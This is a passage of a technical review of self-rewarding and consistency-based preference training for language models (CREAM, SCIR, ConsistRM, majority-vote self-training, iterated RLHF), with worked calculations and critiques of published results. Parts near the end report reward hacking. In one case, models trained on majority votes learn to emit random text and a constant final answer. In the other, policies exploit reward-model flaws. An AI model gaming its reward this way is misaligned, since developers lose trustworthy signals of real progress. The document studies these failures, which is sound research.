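TopOrder finished almost 2 points behind Kendall's tau. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its narrow scope, but switching to TopOrder would also have changed the amount of smoothing. In the main CREAM run, M1 and M2 picked the same best and worst answers on only 19% of prompts, though this is well above the 5% expected by chance. Using that rate directly as C would reverse the labels, and Wang and colleagues don't say how they converted TopOrder into a weight.

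Spearman's coefficient is the more revealing case because using it should have changed very little. The reported Spearman values seem to be on the same 0-to-1 scale as C. On that scale, agreement between M1 and M2 is 0.77 by Spearman and 0.73 by Kendall, and between M2 and M3 it is 0.95 and 0.92. Labels that similar should train similar models, yet the M3 scores differ by 1.23 points. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Kendall's tau is more robust, but chance is at least as likely to explain it. If chance can produce a gap that large, it can also explain the 1.13 points between the average rate and the per-pair rates.

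## Other methods that use agreement or earlier rounds

CREAM's second judge is the previous round's model, which probably makes many of the same mistakes as the current model. Other researchers have looked for a judge whose mistakes differ more, such as a second way of scoring answers with the same model, or the same model's response to a reworded question. A few methods use earlier models as reference models or as sources of rejected answers, without comparing rankings. CREAM softens doubtful labels, while most of the alternatives drop or replace them.

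### Two scores from one model

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's judging prompt and its implicit reward disagree on about half of all pairs. In February 2025, they proposed Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), a training method that pushes the two scores towards agreement.

In each round, the model writes four answers to every prompt, and SCIR picks two of them, A and B, at random. The pair has no label yet. At every training step, the current model judges each pair in two ways. The first gives P, the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B under the implicit reward, with the base model as the reference. The second gives Q, the probability that the model names A as the better answer when a judging prompt shows it both. Zhou and colleagues read Q off the probability of a single token, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict. They average Q over two prompts and both orders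 of the answers, because a model's verdict can depend on which answer comes first.

The consistency loss has one part for each score:

- KL(Q, P̄) + H(Q), which applies if P is confident
- KL(P, Q̄) + H(P), which applies if Q is confident

A bar marks a score that training holds fixed as a target. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. A score counts as confident if it gives either answer a probability above 0.7.

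The KL divergence from Q to P̄ already contains −H(Q), so the two entropies cancel. The first part of the loss is then

−Q log P̄ − (1 − Q) log(1 − P̄).

This loss is linear in Q. If P̄ is 0.8, it falls from 0.92 at Q = 0.5 to 0.50 at Q = 0.8 and 0.22 at Q = 1. The KL divergence alone would be smallest at Q = 0.8, where the two scores match. With the entropy added, training pushes Q to 0 or 1, whichever is closer to P̄.

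CREAM therefore reduces confidence by pulling the implicit reward's probability towards ½, while SCIR increases it by pushing both probabilities away from ½. Zhou and colleagues wanted to rule out a trivial solution in which both scores agree perfectly because they give every pair a probability of ½. However, when both scores make the same mistake, SCIR's loss makes the model more certain of it.

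If both scores are confident but favour different answers, each pulls the other towards its own side. If P is 0.9 and Q is 0.25, for example, the loss pushes Q's log-odds towards A with a strength of 0.41 and P's log-odds towards B with a strength of 0.10. The more confident score always receives the weaker push, so it tends to prevail, even if it is less accurate.

For each pair, SCIR adds this term to the DPO loss with equal weight. It applies the DPO loss only if both scores favour the same answer, and then gives the pair a hard label with that answer as the chosen one. The labels can change within a round because the model recomputes them at every step.

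This filter only partly handles near-ties. If P and Q are both 0.51, they are too close to 0.5 to qualify for the consistency loss, but both are above 0.5, so DPO treats A as a certain winner. Two independent scores would agree by chance on half of all true ties, so the filter would remove only the other half. The remaining ties would get the same hard labels as in plain self-rewarding.

SCIR also changes the reference model. DPO normally measures the margin against the model at the start of the round, while SCIR's implicit reward measures it against the base model, and the two margins can have different signs. For each pair, Zhou and colleagues use as the DPO reference whichever of these models favours the chosen answer more strongly. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 2 under the base model and by 5 under the round's starting model. The starting model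 is then the reference, so training has to raise the difference above 5, which makes the margin positive against both models.

They contrast this with CREAM, which they describe as selecting consistent preference data across rounds, although its main algorithm keeps every pair.

### SCIR's results and ablations

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 6,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 examples of judging, then ran three preference rounds with prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

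| Source of labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging prompt (plain self-rewarding) | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| External reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

SCIR finished 14 points above plain self-rewarding and 9 points above training on labels from a separate reward model. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 24% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too small for chance in the choice of prompts to explain these gaps. On instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, SCIR rose from 22.06 to 35.02, while plain self-rewarding rose from 23.52 to 26.74 after one round and then fell to 24.01.

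With the plain baseline's judging prompt, the first of these models picked the right answer only about 50% of the time on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. This is no better than chance. A judge that guesses will disagree with any other judge on about half of all pairs, however accurate the other judge is. The disagreement rate of about 50% may therefore be poor evidence about the implicit reward.

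Another of their measurements supports this reading. On pairs from the previous round, which the model had already trained on, the two scores still disagreed 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% of the time in successive rounds. Zhou and colleagues note that the implicit reward usually matches the labels it was trained on, and that those labels came from the previous round's judging prompt. If so, the judging prompt produced the opposite verdict on nearly half of the pairs just one round later. They suggest that the judge may have improved between rounds, but random verdicts would also disagree with the earlier labels about half the time.

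With a better judge, labels do seem more likely to be correct when the scores agree. Zhou and colleagues report that labels on which both scores agreed were more accurate on RewardBench than labels from either score alone. For the instruction-tuned model, the accuracy of these labels rose from round to round under SCIR and fell under plain self-rewarding.

SCIR differs from the baselines in several ways besides the consistency loss, so Zhou and colleagues removed its parts one at a time:

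| Part removed in the last round | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.92 |
| Several judging prompts | 23.84 |
| Choice between two reference models | 23.58 |
| Correction for length in the scores | 23.44 |
| Consistency loss | 22.69 |
| DPO on agreed pairs | 22.43 |

Without the consistency loss, the model still reached a win rate of 22.69, more than twice that of plain self-rewarding. But each of these runs repeated only the last round, starting from a model already trained for two full rounds of SCIR, with a win rate of 18.49. Consistency training in those earlier rounds had already raised the agreement between the two scores. The last round added 6.43 points with the loss and 4.20 without it, a difference of 2.23, which is only about one standard error. The ablation therefore cannot show how a model would have done without the loss from the beginning.

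Removing the DPO term barely reduced the improvement either. The consistency loss can replace that term because raising P means raising the margin between the answers, which DPO also does.

The evidence for SCIR barely overlaps with the evidence for CREAM. CREAM improved accuracy on questions with known answers. Under SCIR, accuracy stayed at about 36% on GSM8K and about 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate and to training prompts unlike those tests. They did not run CREAM as a baseline, so there is no direct comparison of soft labels and filtering.

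### Labels built from past and present votes

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement over time to train a generative reward model, which reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique and picks the better answer. Developers can use these choices to train a separate model that writes answers.

In ConsistRM, the reward model writes eight critiques for each pair of answers, each with a verdict. A verdict counts as +1 if it favours answer B and −1 if it favours A, and the average is the current vote. ConsistRM also averages the labels the pair received earlier in training. (The printed formula divides the sum of n past labels by n − 1, but the pseudocode uses the ordinary average.) It adds the two averages, and the sign of the sum becomes the pair's new pseudo-label, which stands in for a human label. If the sum is zero, the pair gives no reward on that pass.

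Suppose both earlier labels for a pair favoured B, so the average of past labels is 1. If only three of the eight new verdicts favour B, the current vote is −0.25 and the sum is 0.75. The label stays with B, although most of the new verdicts favour A. Even eight verdicts for A would only bring the sum to zero, so a label with a unanimous history cannot reverse in one step. Training passes over the data only four times, so the initial model's verdict on a pair strongly influences its later labels.

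An output earns 1 point if its verdict matches the pseudo-label and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Outputs that also have a typical critique earn a critique reward of 0.1. To find typical critiques, Liang and colleagues convert the critiques into vectors with an embedding model and rank them by their similarity to the others for the same pair. They assume that critiques with similar content reflect a more reliable judgement. Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes an output more probable if its reward is above the average for the same input.

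The training pairs come from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human preference labels. Liang and colleagues describe ConsistRM as needing no human annotation, and its rewards use none. But they used the human labels to remove every pair that the untrained model judged correctly in all eight attempts. A developer without human labels could not repeat this filtering, which left 13,236 pairs for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and 12,098 for the 8-billion version.

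The main baseline is standard reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses GRPO with human labels as the reward. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks for reward models:

| Model | Fine-tuning on human labels | ConsistRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 69.8 | 71.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 72.5 | 73.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 75.6 | 76.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 57.2 | 58.8 | 1.6 |

Liang and colleagues report an average gain of 1.5% in the abstract of the version published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. The four gains in the table average about 1.3 points.

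It is surprising that a model's own labels beat human ones. On the 4-billion-parameter model, nearly the whole gain comes from JudgeBench, where the score rose from 51.1 to 56.1. The other four scores changed by 0.4 points or less. JudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if the model gives it with the answers in either order, so ConsistRM may have improved the score mainly by making the model's verdicts more consistent. Liang and colleagues also report this consistency as a separate benefit. When they applied the same two-order test to RewardBench, ConsistRM scored 74.2 and fine-tuning on human labels scored 71.4.

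Their ablations on the 8-billion-parameter model show which part matters most:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| Without the current vote | 72.3 |
| Without the critique reward | 72.2 |
| Without past labels | 70.4 |
| Untrained model | 70.9 |

Without past labels, the method becomes majority voting with a critique reward, and training left the model slightly worse than before, so the result depends on past labels. Without the current vote, a pair's label would be the sign of its own history, so by the printed formula it would never change from the initial model's verdict. That version still scored 72.3, about the same as fine-tuning on human labels. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a frozen copy of the initial model is a safer judge than one that keeps training on its own labels. Some of the apparent agreement over time may come from repeating the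 first label.

Liang and colleagues also compared the pseudo-labels with the human labels. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80.25% at the start to 91.50% after 320 training steps. The paper gives no accuracy for the current vote alone, so this comparison doesn't show how much the past labels contributed. When the researchers used the human labels to remove the pairs with wrong pseudo-labels and trained again, the average score went from 73.5 to 73.3, so the remaining wrong labels did no measurable harm at this level of accuracy.

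### Rephrased questions and repeated passes

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on mathematical problems. A model can label its own attempts at these by majority vote, but it may then settle on a wrong answer that it gives consistently. One version of the method asks each question in two wordings and labels attempts at each wording with the majority answer to the other. Another takes the majority answer from a teacher model, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the model's own earlier parameters, so it closely resembles CREAM's previous-round judge. A third version combines both ideas. An attempt that differs from its assigned label gets no reward, even if it matches the majority of the model's own attempts. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods across mathematics benchmarks. On an 8-billion-parameter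 Qwen3 model, the rephrasing version scored 93.70% on GSM8K, compared with 89.76% for ordinary majority voting and 87.26% for training on the correct answers. However, all three versions scored slightly below majority voting on AIME 2024, a harder competition.

A month before CREAM appeared, *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, a separate group from CREAM's designers) combined self-generated pairs with a two-sided loss like CREAM's. The method trains a classifier on labelled preferences to predict whether a pair's label is right, and runs it ten times on each new pair with random parts of the network switched off. If the ten predictions disagree, the pair counts as uncertain, and training uses fewer such pairs. This measure can mistake a near-tie for a reliable pair, because ten predictions of exactly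 0.5 agree perfectly. The printed formula for softening labels must be wrong, because it puts a weight of at least ½ on the reversed pair, and close to 1 in a large dataset, which would reverse almost every label. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 13.04%, compared with 9.12% for ordinary DPO. It scored 10.84% when training used every pair and 12.70% when it kept the selection but used hard labels, so choosing the pairs contributed more than softening their labels.

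### Earlier models as a reference

In many iterative versions of DPO, the model from the previous round becomes the reference for the next. Fu and Xue (*TPMM-DPO*, May 2026) argue that this passes errors on, because the next round measures its margins against a model that has learned from wrong labels. They replace this reference with a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far, including the initial fine-tuned model.

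The averaging takes place parameter by parameter. If a parameter has the values 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 in three successive models, and the models have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the merged model gets 1.36. Training learns the weights while it holds the models themselves fixed. It lowers the loss

−log σ(β [log π(y) − log π(y′)]) − λH,

where π is the merged model, y and y′ are the chosen and rejected answers, and H is the entropy of the weights. The first term favours weights that make the merged model rank the answers as the labels do. The second rewards an even spread. Without it, the weights tended to collapse onto a single model and the final win rate was 63.0%. The best setting, λ = 0.1, gave 68.4%, and at λ = 0.5 the weights became almost equal and the win rate fell to 64.8%.

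Such a reference could limit inherited errors. Suppose earlier rounds raised the log-probability of answer A relative to answer B by 20, and the merged model has only half of this difference. With the previous model as the reference, the new round starts at a margin of 0, and a label for either answer has a weight of 0.5 in the update. With the merged model as the reference and β = 0.1, the margin in favour of A starts at 1, so a label for A has a weight of 0.27 and a label for B has a weight of 0.73. New labels therefore reverse what the model learned in earlier rounds more strongly than they reinforce it. This would help if the earlier labels were wrong, but slow learning if they were right.

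Fu and Xue tested the method on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, using prompts from a public dataset of helpful dialogues. After each round, the model wrote new answers, and the researchers randomly reversed a fixed share of the new labels. The table gives win rates against the initial fine-tuned model, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano. Both methods use the same reference in the first round, so their results for that round are identical.

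| Labels reversed | Both methods, round 1 | Ordinary iterative DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 63.9 | 70.8 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 59.7 | 68.4 | 8.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 3.6 |

With 10% of labels reversed, ordinary DPO peaked at 61.5% in the second round and then declined, while TPMM-DPO kept improving. Fu and Xue attribute this advantage to greater robustness against noise. But TPMM-DPO was 6.9 points ahead even when they reversed no labels, so most of its lead comes from something else. When they reversed half of the labels, the labels carried no information and neither method improved on the initial model. With 70% reversed, both methods got worse every round, and TPMM-DPO followed the bad labels less closely.

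The merged reference may help because it stays nearer to the initial model and so limits how far training drifts. The simplest way to get this effect would be to keep the initial model as the reference in every round, but Fu and Xue do not include this comparison. With 10% of labels reversed, an equal average of the models reached 63.7%, and the learned weights did 4.7 points better. The learned weights also beat rDPO by 2.5 points in a test that suits rDPO, whose correction assumes random reversals.

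TPMM-DPO has not yet been tested on the problem that CREAM addresses. Its labels came from UltraRM-13B, a separate, fixed reward model, so a wrong label could damage the policy and the reference but not the reward model. The errors added to the labels were also random, unlike those of a self-labelling model. A merged reference could be combined with self-made labels, but it is not known whether this would slow the decline in label quality.

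### Earlier and later models as sources of answers

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the two answers in a pair become more alike as self-rewarding continues. Over four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Later rounds therefore contain more of the near-ties that produce overconfident labels. The paper's method changes the answers but keeps the labels hard. Rejected answers come from the initial fine-tuned model whenever its worst answer scores below the current model's worst. Chosen answers can come from a temporary "future" model, which is trained first and then discarded. The current model scores all the answers with a judging prompt. Two rounds of this method reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for four rounds of plain self-rewarding, which took about the same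 computation. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers, since a version without the future model reached 29.06% after four rounds. On Llama 3.1 70B, the lead over plain self-rewarding was under 1 point. The method also risks teaching the model to avoid harmless features that distinguish its old answers from newer ones.

### How each method treats disagreement

The table sets these methods beside CREAM. TPMM-DPO and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* use earlier rounds but do not check one judgement against another.

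| Method | Judgements compared | Time of comparison | Effect of disagreement on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | Rankings by the current model and the previous round's model | Once per round, before training | Softens all labels in the round equally |
| SCIR | Judging prompt and implicit reward of the current model | Every training step | Drops the pair from the DPO loss, while a separate loss pushes the scores together |
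| ConsistRM | Current votes on a pair and its past labels | Each time the pair comes up | Replaces the current majority if the past outweighs it, or drops the label if they cancel |
| Co-rewarding, rephrasing version | Answers to two wordings of a question | Every training step | Replaces the majority answer with the one from the other wording |
| Co-rewarding, teacher version | Answers of the current model and a slowly updated teacher | Every training step | Replaces the model's majority answer with the teacher's |
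| Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization | Ten passes of one classifier | Once per round, before training | Drops many uncertain pairs, and is meant to soften the labels of the rest |
| TPMM-DPO | None | Merges models between rounds | None: changes the reference model |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | None | Collects answers from other models in each round | None: changes the answers in the pair |

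## Whether agreement between rounds shows that a label is right

CREAM softens labels less when two rounds of a model agree, on the assumption that the labels are then more likely to be right. Wang and colleagues measured how often successive rounds agree and how often their rankings are right, but not whether the rankings are right more often when the rounds agree.

### Agreement and accuracy in CREAM's runs

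Wang and colleagues report these values of the consistency rate C for Llama 3:

| Models compared | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| M2 and M3 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| M3 and M4 | not reported | 0.87 |
| M4 and M5 | not reported | 0.89 |
| M5 and M6 | not reported | 0.81 |

CREAM's 0.73 conflicts with the 0.39 in the breakdown of its training examples, probably because the two figures come from different measurements. In the breakdown, the rates for individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is close to the 0.21 reported for plain self-rewarding and above the 0.18 reported for CREAM. The breakdown's row may be a copy from the plain run, or it may compare M1 with M0, a comparison both runs share because they start from the same M1. Wang and colleagues' published commands fit the second explanation, but they come without results, so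 they don't confirm it. For M1 against M2, 0.73 is the safer figure because its table names those two models.

Both values of C for plain self-rewarding are below 0.5, the rate for two unrelated rankings. Random noise on near-ties can lower agreement to 0.5 but not below it, so something must have systematically reversed part of the ranking. Low agreement proves that many labels are wrong. If every pair had a better answer, one model would be wrong in each disagreement, so a C of 0.46 would mean that the two models' average accuracy was at most 73%. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two models can agree on every pair and be wrong on most of them.

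Wang and colleagues checked the rankings directly on answer pairs from RewardBench, which covers tasks outside the training data, and on self-generated pairs for which GPT-4o chose the winner. CREAM ranked more accurately than the baselines, but accuracy was at most about 70%, which they concede is unsatisfying.

CREAM had higher agreement and higher accuracy than plain self-rewarding, and Wang and colleagues take its results as evidence that agreement is a useful signal. But softer labels could have produced the two effects separately, raising accuracy by keeping the model from learning its own mistakes too firmly and raising agreement by keeping successive rounds close together. In CREAM's long training run, agreement was highest between M2 and M3, while M4 had the best benchmark average, though the differences in accuracy after M3 are too small to read much into.

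Disagreement between rounds can coincide with a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the date six weeks after 5 March, which is 16 April. The plain method's M2 answered 5 April and ranked that answer first, while M3 ranked it third.

Most of the training prompts came from benchmarks with answer keys, so one could test directly whether agreement shows that a label is right. Among pairs with one right and one wrong answer, one would count how often the model chose the right one, both when the previous round agreed and when it didn't. If the rate is clearly higher when the previous round agreed, agreement is informative. Wang and colleagues had the keys, since they used them for the Oracle baseline, but they don't report this comparison.

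### How much a second judge can add

Suppose two judges each pick the better answer on 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%. They therefore agree on 58% of pairs, and the agreed label is right 84% of the time (49/58). On the other 42%, each judge is right half the time, so little is lost by leaving those pairs out of training.

If the judges make all the same errors, they agree on every pair, and the agreed labels are right 70% of the time, the same as with one judge.

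Real judges fall somewhere between these cases. Let p be the accuracy of each judge and A the rate at which they agree. Since each judge is right on half of the pairs they disagree about, the accuracy on agreed pairs must be

½ + (p − ½) / A.

For judges with an accuracy of 70%, this gives:

| Agreement rate | Pairs on which both are wrong | Correlation between errors | Accuracy on agreed pairs |
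|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 9% | 0 | 84% |
| 0.73 | 16.5% | 0.36 | 77% |
| 0.81 | 20.5% | 0.55 | 75% |
| 0.92 | 26% | 0.81 | 72% |
| 1.00 | 30% | 1 | 70% |

When each judge's own accuracy is fixed, more agreement means that the judges share more of their errors, so accuracy on the agreed pairs falls. CREAM's rule instead treats the labels as more certain when C is higher. With C at 0.92, the loss treats every chosen answer as having a 92% chance of being the better one. If the rankings are right 70% of the time, that label is still overconfident, though less so than a hard one.

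The pairs in the loss may be easier than average, since each consists of the top and bottom answers out of five. Their labels could then be more than 70% accurate, and a soft label of 0.92 would be less excessive.

### How independent two rounds can be

Wang and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile with independent errors. Two judges that were each right 70% of the time and erred independently would agree on 58% of pairs, but M2 and M3 agreed on 92%. To agree that often with independent errors, each would have to be right about 96% of the time. The measured accuracy of 70% may be too low, because it was judged against GPT-4o's choices, which are partly arbitrary on near-ties. But GPT-4o would have to name the wrong winner on more than a quarter of pairs for 96% accuracy to measure as 70%. Accuracy was no better on RewardBench, where the winners are known.

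The models agree even more often on the pairs used for training. In the breakdown for M2 and M3, 94.7% of prompts have an agreement rate in the top fifth of the scale. At that level, both models must rank the chosen answer above the rejected one, so they can disagree on at most 5.3% of the training labels. If 30% of those labels are wrong, the two models agree on at least 82% of the wrong ones. If 15% are wrong, they agree on at least 64% of them.

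Some of this agreement follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. M3's implicit reward for an answer is log π₃ − log π₀, which equals M2's implicit reward plus the latest change, log π₃ − log π₂. M3 therefore reverses M2's order on a pair only if the latest change favours the other answer by more than the gap between M2's rewards for the two answers. If M2 prefers answer A by 8 and the latest change favours B by 3, M3 still prefers A by 5, and the two rounds agree. If M2 had preferred A by only 2, the same change would have reversed the order.

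Suppose that M2's differences and the latest changes vary independently from pair to pair, each following a normal distribution centred on zero. If the two have the same spread, M2 and M3 agree on 75% of pairs. If the latest changes have a quarter of the spread of M2's differences, the models agree on 92%. The calculation doesn't take into account which answers are better, so a C of 0.92 may show only that the last round changed the model little compared with everything before it. A learning rate of zero would make C exactly 1. Soft labels would also raise C without making any label more accurate, because they limit how far a round moves the model.

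Label smoothing with a hand-set rate would be a useful control, because it also restrains the model but does not use agreement. If C rose as much with this smoothing as with CREAM, the rise under CREAM would be little evidence that the labels are right. Wang and colleagues report C only for CREAM and the plain method.

Successive rounds also agree because each learns from the one before. M3 is trained on M2's labels, and Zhou and colleagues observe that a model's implicit reward usually stays close to the labels it was trained on. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they argue that C will rarely approach 0. But it also makes M2 a poor check on M3, which may have learned M2's mistakes. Because the comparison uses newly written answers, M3 has to apply what it learned rather than repeat memorised labels. This is probably easiest for simple features such as length or a familiar opening.

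Wang and colleagues justify the method by arguing that preferences on true ties oscillate from round to round. If ties were the only source of disagreement, two rounds would agree on every clear pair and on half of the ties. A C of 0.73 would then mean that 54% of pairs were ties, and a C of 0.92 that 16% were. It is hard to see why ties would become so much rarer in a single round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* found the opposite trend under plain self-rewarding, where the answers in a pair became more alike. The rise in C is easier to explain if the model is settling into its existing preferences.

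Oscillation also requires noise to outweigh the model's systematic biases. A bias towards longer answers is a common case where it does not. Zhou and colleagues report that internal reward models share this bias with other reward models, and correct for it by subtracting a penalty proportional to length from the scores. CREAM has no such correction, and comparing two rounds that both favour longer answers will not reveal the bias.

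Suppose a shared preference for length leads both rounds to the wrong answer on 20% of pairs. On the rest, each round is right 87.5% of the time, with independent errors, so each round's overall accuracy is again 70%. The rounds agree on 82.5% of pairs, and 74% of the agreed labels are right. Disagreement flags seven in eight of the current model's independent errors but none of the errors caused by the preference for length, which are the ones that build up in a self-labelling loop.

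Agreement is more informative when the two judges use different scoring methods. Zhou and colleagues found that labels were more accurate when a judging prompt and the implicit reward agreed, although this compared two kinds of score rather than two rounds of the same kind. An external reward model should also have different biases from the policy. Using one as CREAM's second judge improved Llama 2's accuracy on four of the five benchmarks, but the results for Llama 3 were mixed.

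### Training on majority votes

Mathematical reasoning provides a clearer test because every problem has a known answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using agreement among its own solutions as the reward, without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more probable.

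The researchers trained on three sets of problems and tested on three separate sets of competition problems. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each training set. With two of them, MATH and older AIME problems, its peak accuracy essentially matched that of a model trained on the correct answers. Agreement between rounds therefore tracked correctness well enough at first to be used in place of correct answers.

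On the third and largest set, DAPO, with 17,398 problems, test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving it gradually. The self-assigned reward jumped when accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write an essentially random string of tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward, so the collapse is an optimal solution to the task they set.

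*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a clear example in which a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. After 846 steps, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right expression for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. All its attempts gave the same final answer, so each earned full reward.

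Training on majority votes can also entrench a wrong answer to a single problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) presents a proposition that such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. If that answer is wrong at the start, further training makes it more likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". It describes one safeguard that monitors whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold, but notes that the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

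Majority voting failed in mathematics, even though agreement should be stronger evidence there than in preference labelling. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so two independent mistakes rarely coincide. If two attempts are each right 70% of the time and the mistakes spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the attempts are right in 98% of the cases where they agree. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so two wrong judges always agree, and the figure drops to 84%.

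Majority-vote training, however, rewards the model for agreeing with itself, whereas CREAM computes C before each round and holds it fixed, so no gradient pushes the next model towards agreement. This removes the direct incentive for the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, and CREAM showed no such collapse in five rounds. Even so, agreement can reach its maximum while accuracy falls, so a developer cannot use a rising C to confirm that training is going well. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled validation set to decide when to stop training, which would serve the same purpose in CREAM.

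Wrong labels don't always spoil training, either. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why majority-vote rewards often work almost as well as verified ones. It examines whether the errors between the two reward sources have a shared component across a whole batch, rather than looking at each prompt separately. Errors that pull the model in different directions largely cancel in the average update, while errors with a common direction add up. This could explain how a self-labelling model improves even though many of its labels are wrong. It gives less reason to trust comparisons between rounds, because the errors they miss are mainly the shared ones.

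According to the same work, gains from training without labels can also come from contamination (the model has already seen the test material) or from rewards unrelated to correctness. The early gains in the majority-vote experiments may therefore make the votes look more informative than they were.

### Fresh labels in every round

Outside labels, which self-rewarding lacks, would help, but they do not make repeated training safe by themselves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines overoptimisation in a training loop that receives new labels in every round. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy raises its score from a trained reward model by exploiting that model's flaws instead of giving better answers.

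In each of four rounds, the current policy, a model with 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human labellers and picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these labels and then optimised the policy against it. Because the gold model never changed, they could check whether raising the smaller model's score also raised the gold score. They ran most settings with eight different random seeds, so their results depend less on chance than CREAM's single runs.

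The trained reward models came closer to the gold model from round to round, and overoptimisation shrank. But for most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four, whatever the design. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was more robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve.

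Wolf and colleagues also tested several ways of using earlier rounds. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. Training the new reward model on the labels from every round together worked much better than these ways of reusing the old reward models, even though each old model had learned from a new batch of outside labels. CREAM's previous-round judge has no such independent source, since its training labels came from the model itself or from the model before it.

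The policies and reward models were very small, and the training algorithm was not DPO, so gains may level off at a different point in self-rewarding. The gold model also only simulated human judgement. But the policies in this loop carried early errors into later rounds even though training could not corrupt the labeller. A self-labelling loop is exposed to the same policy errors, and its labels may also be getting worse.
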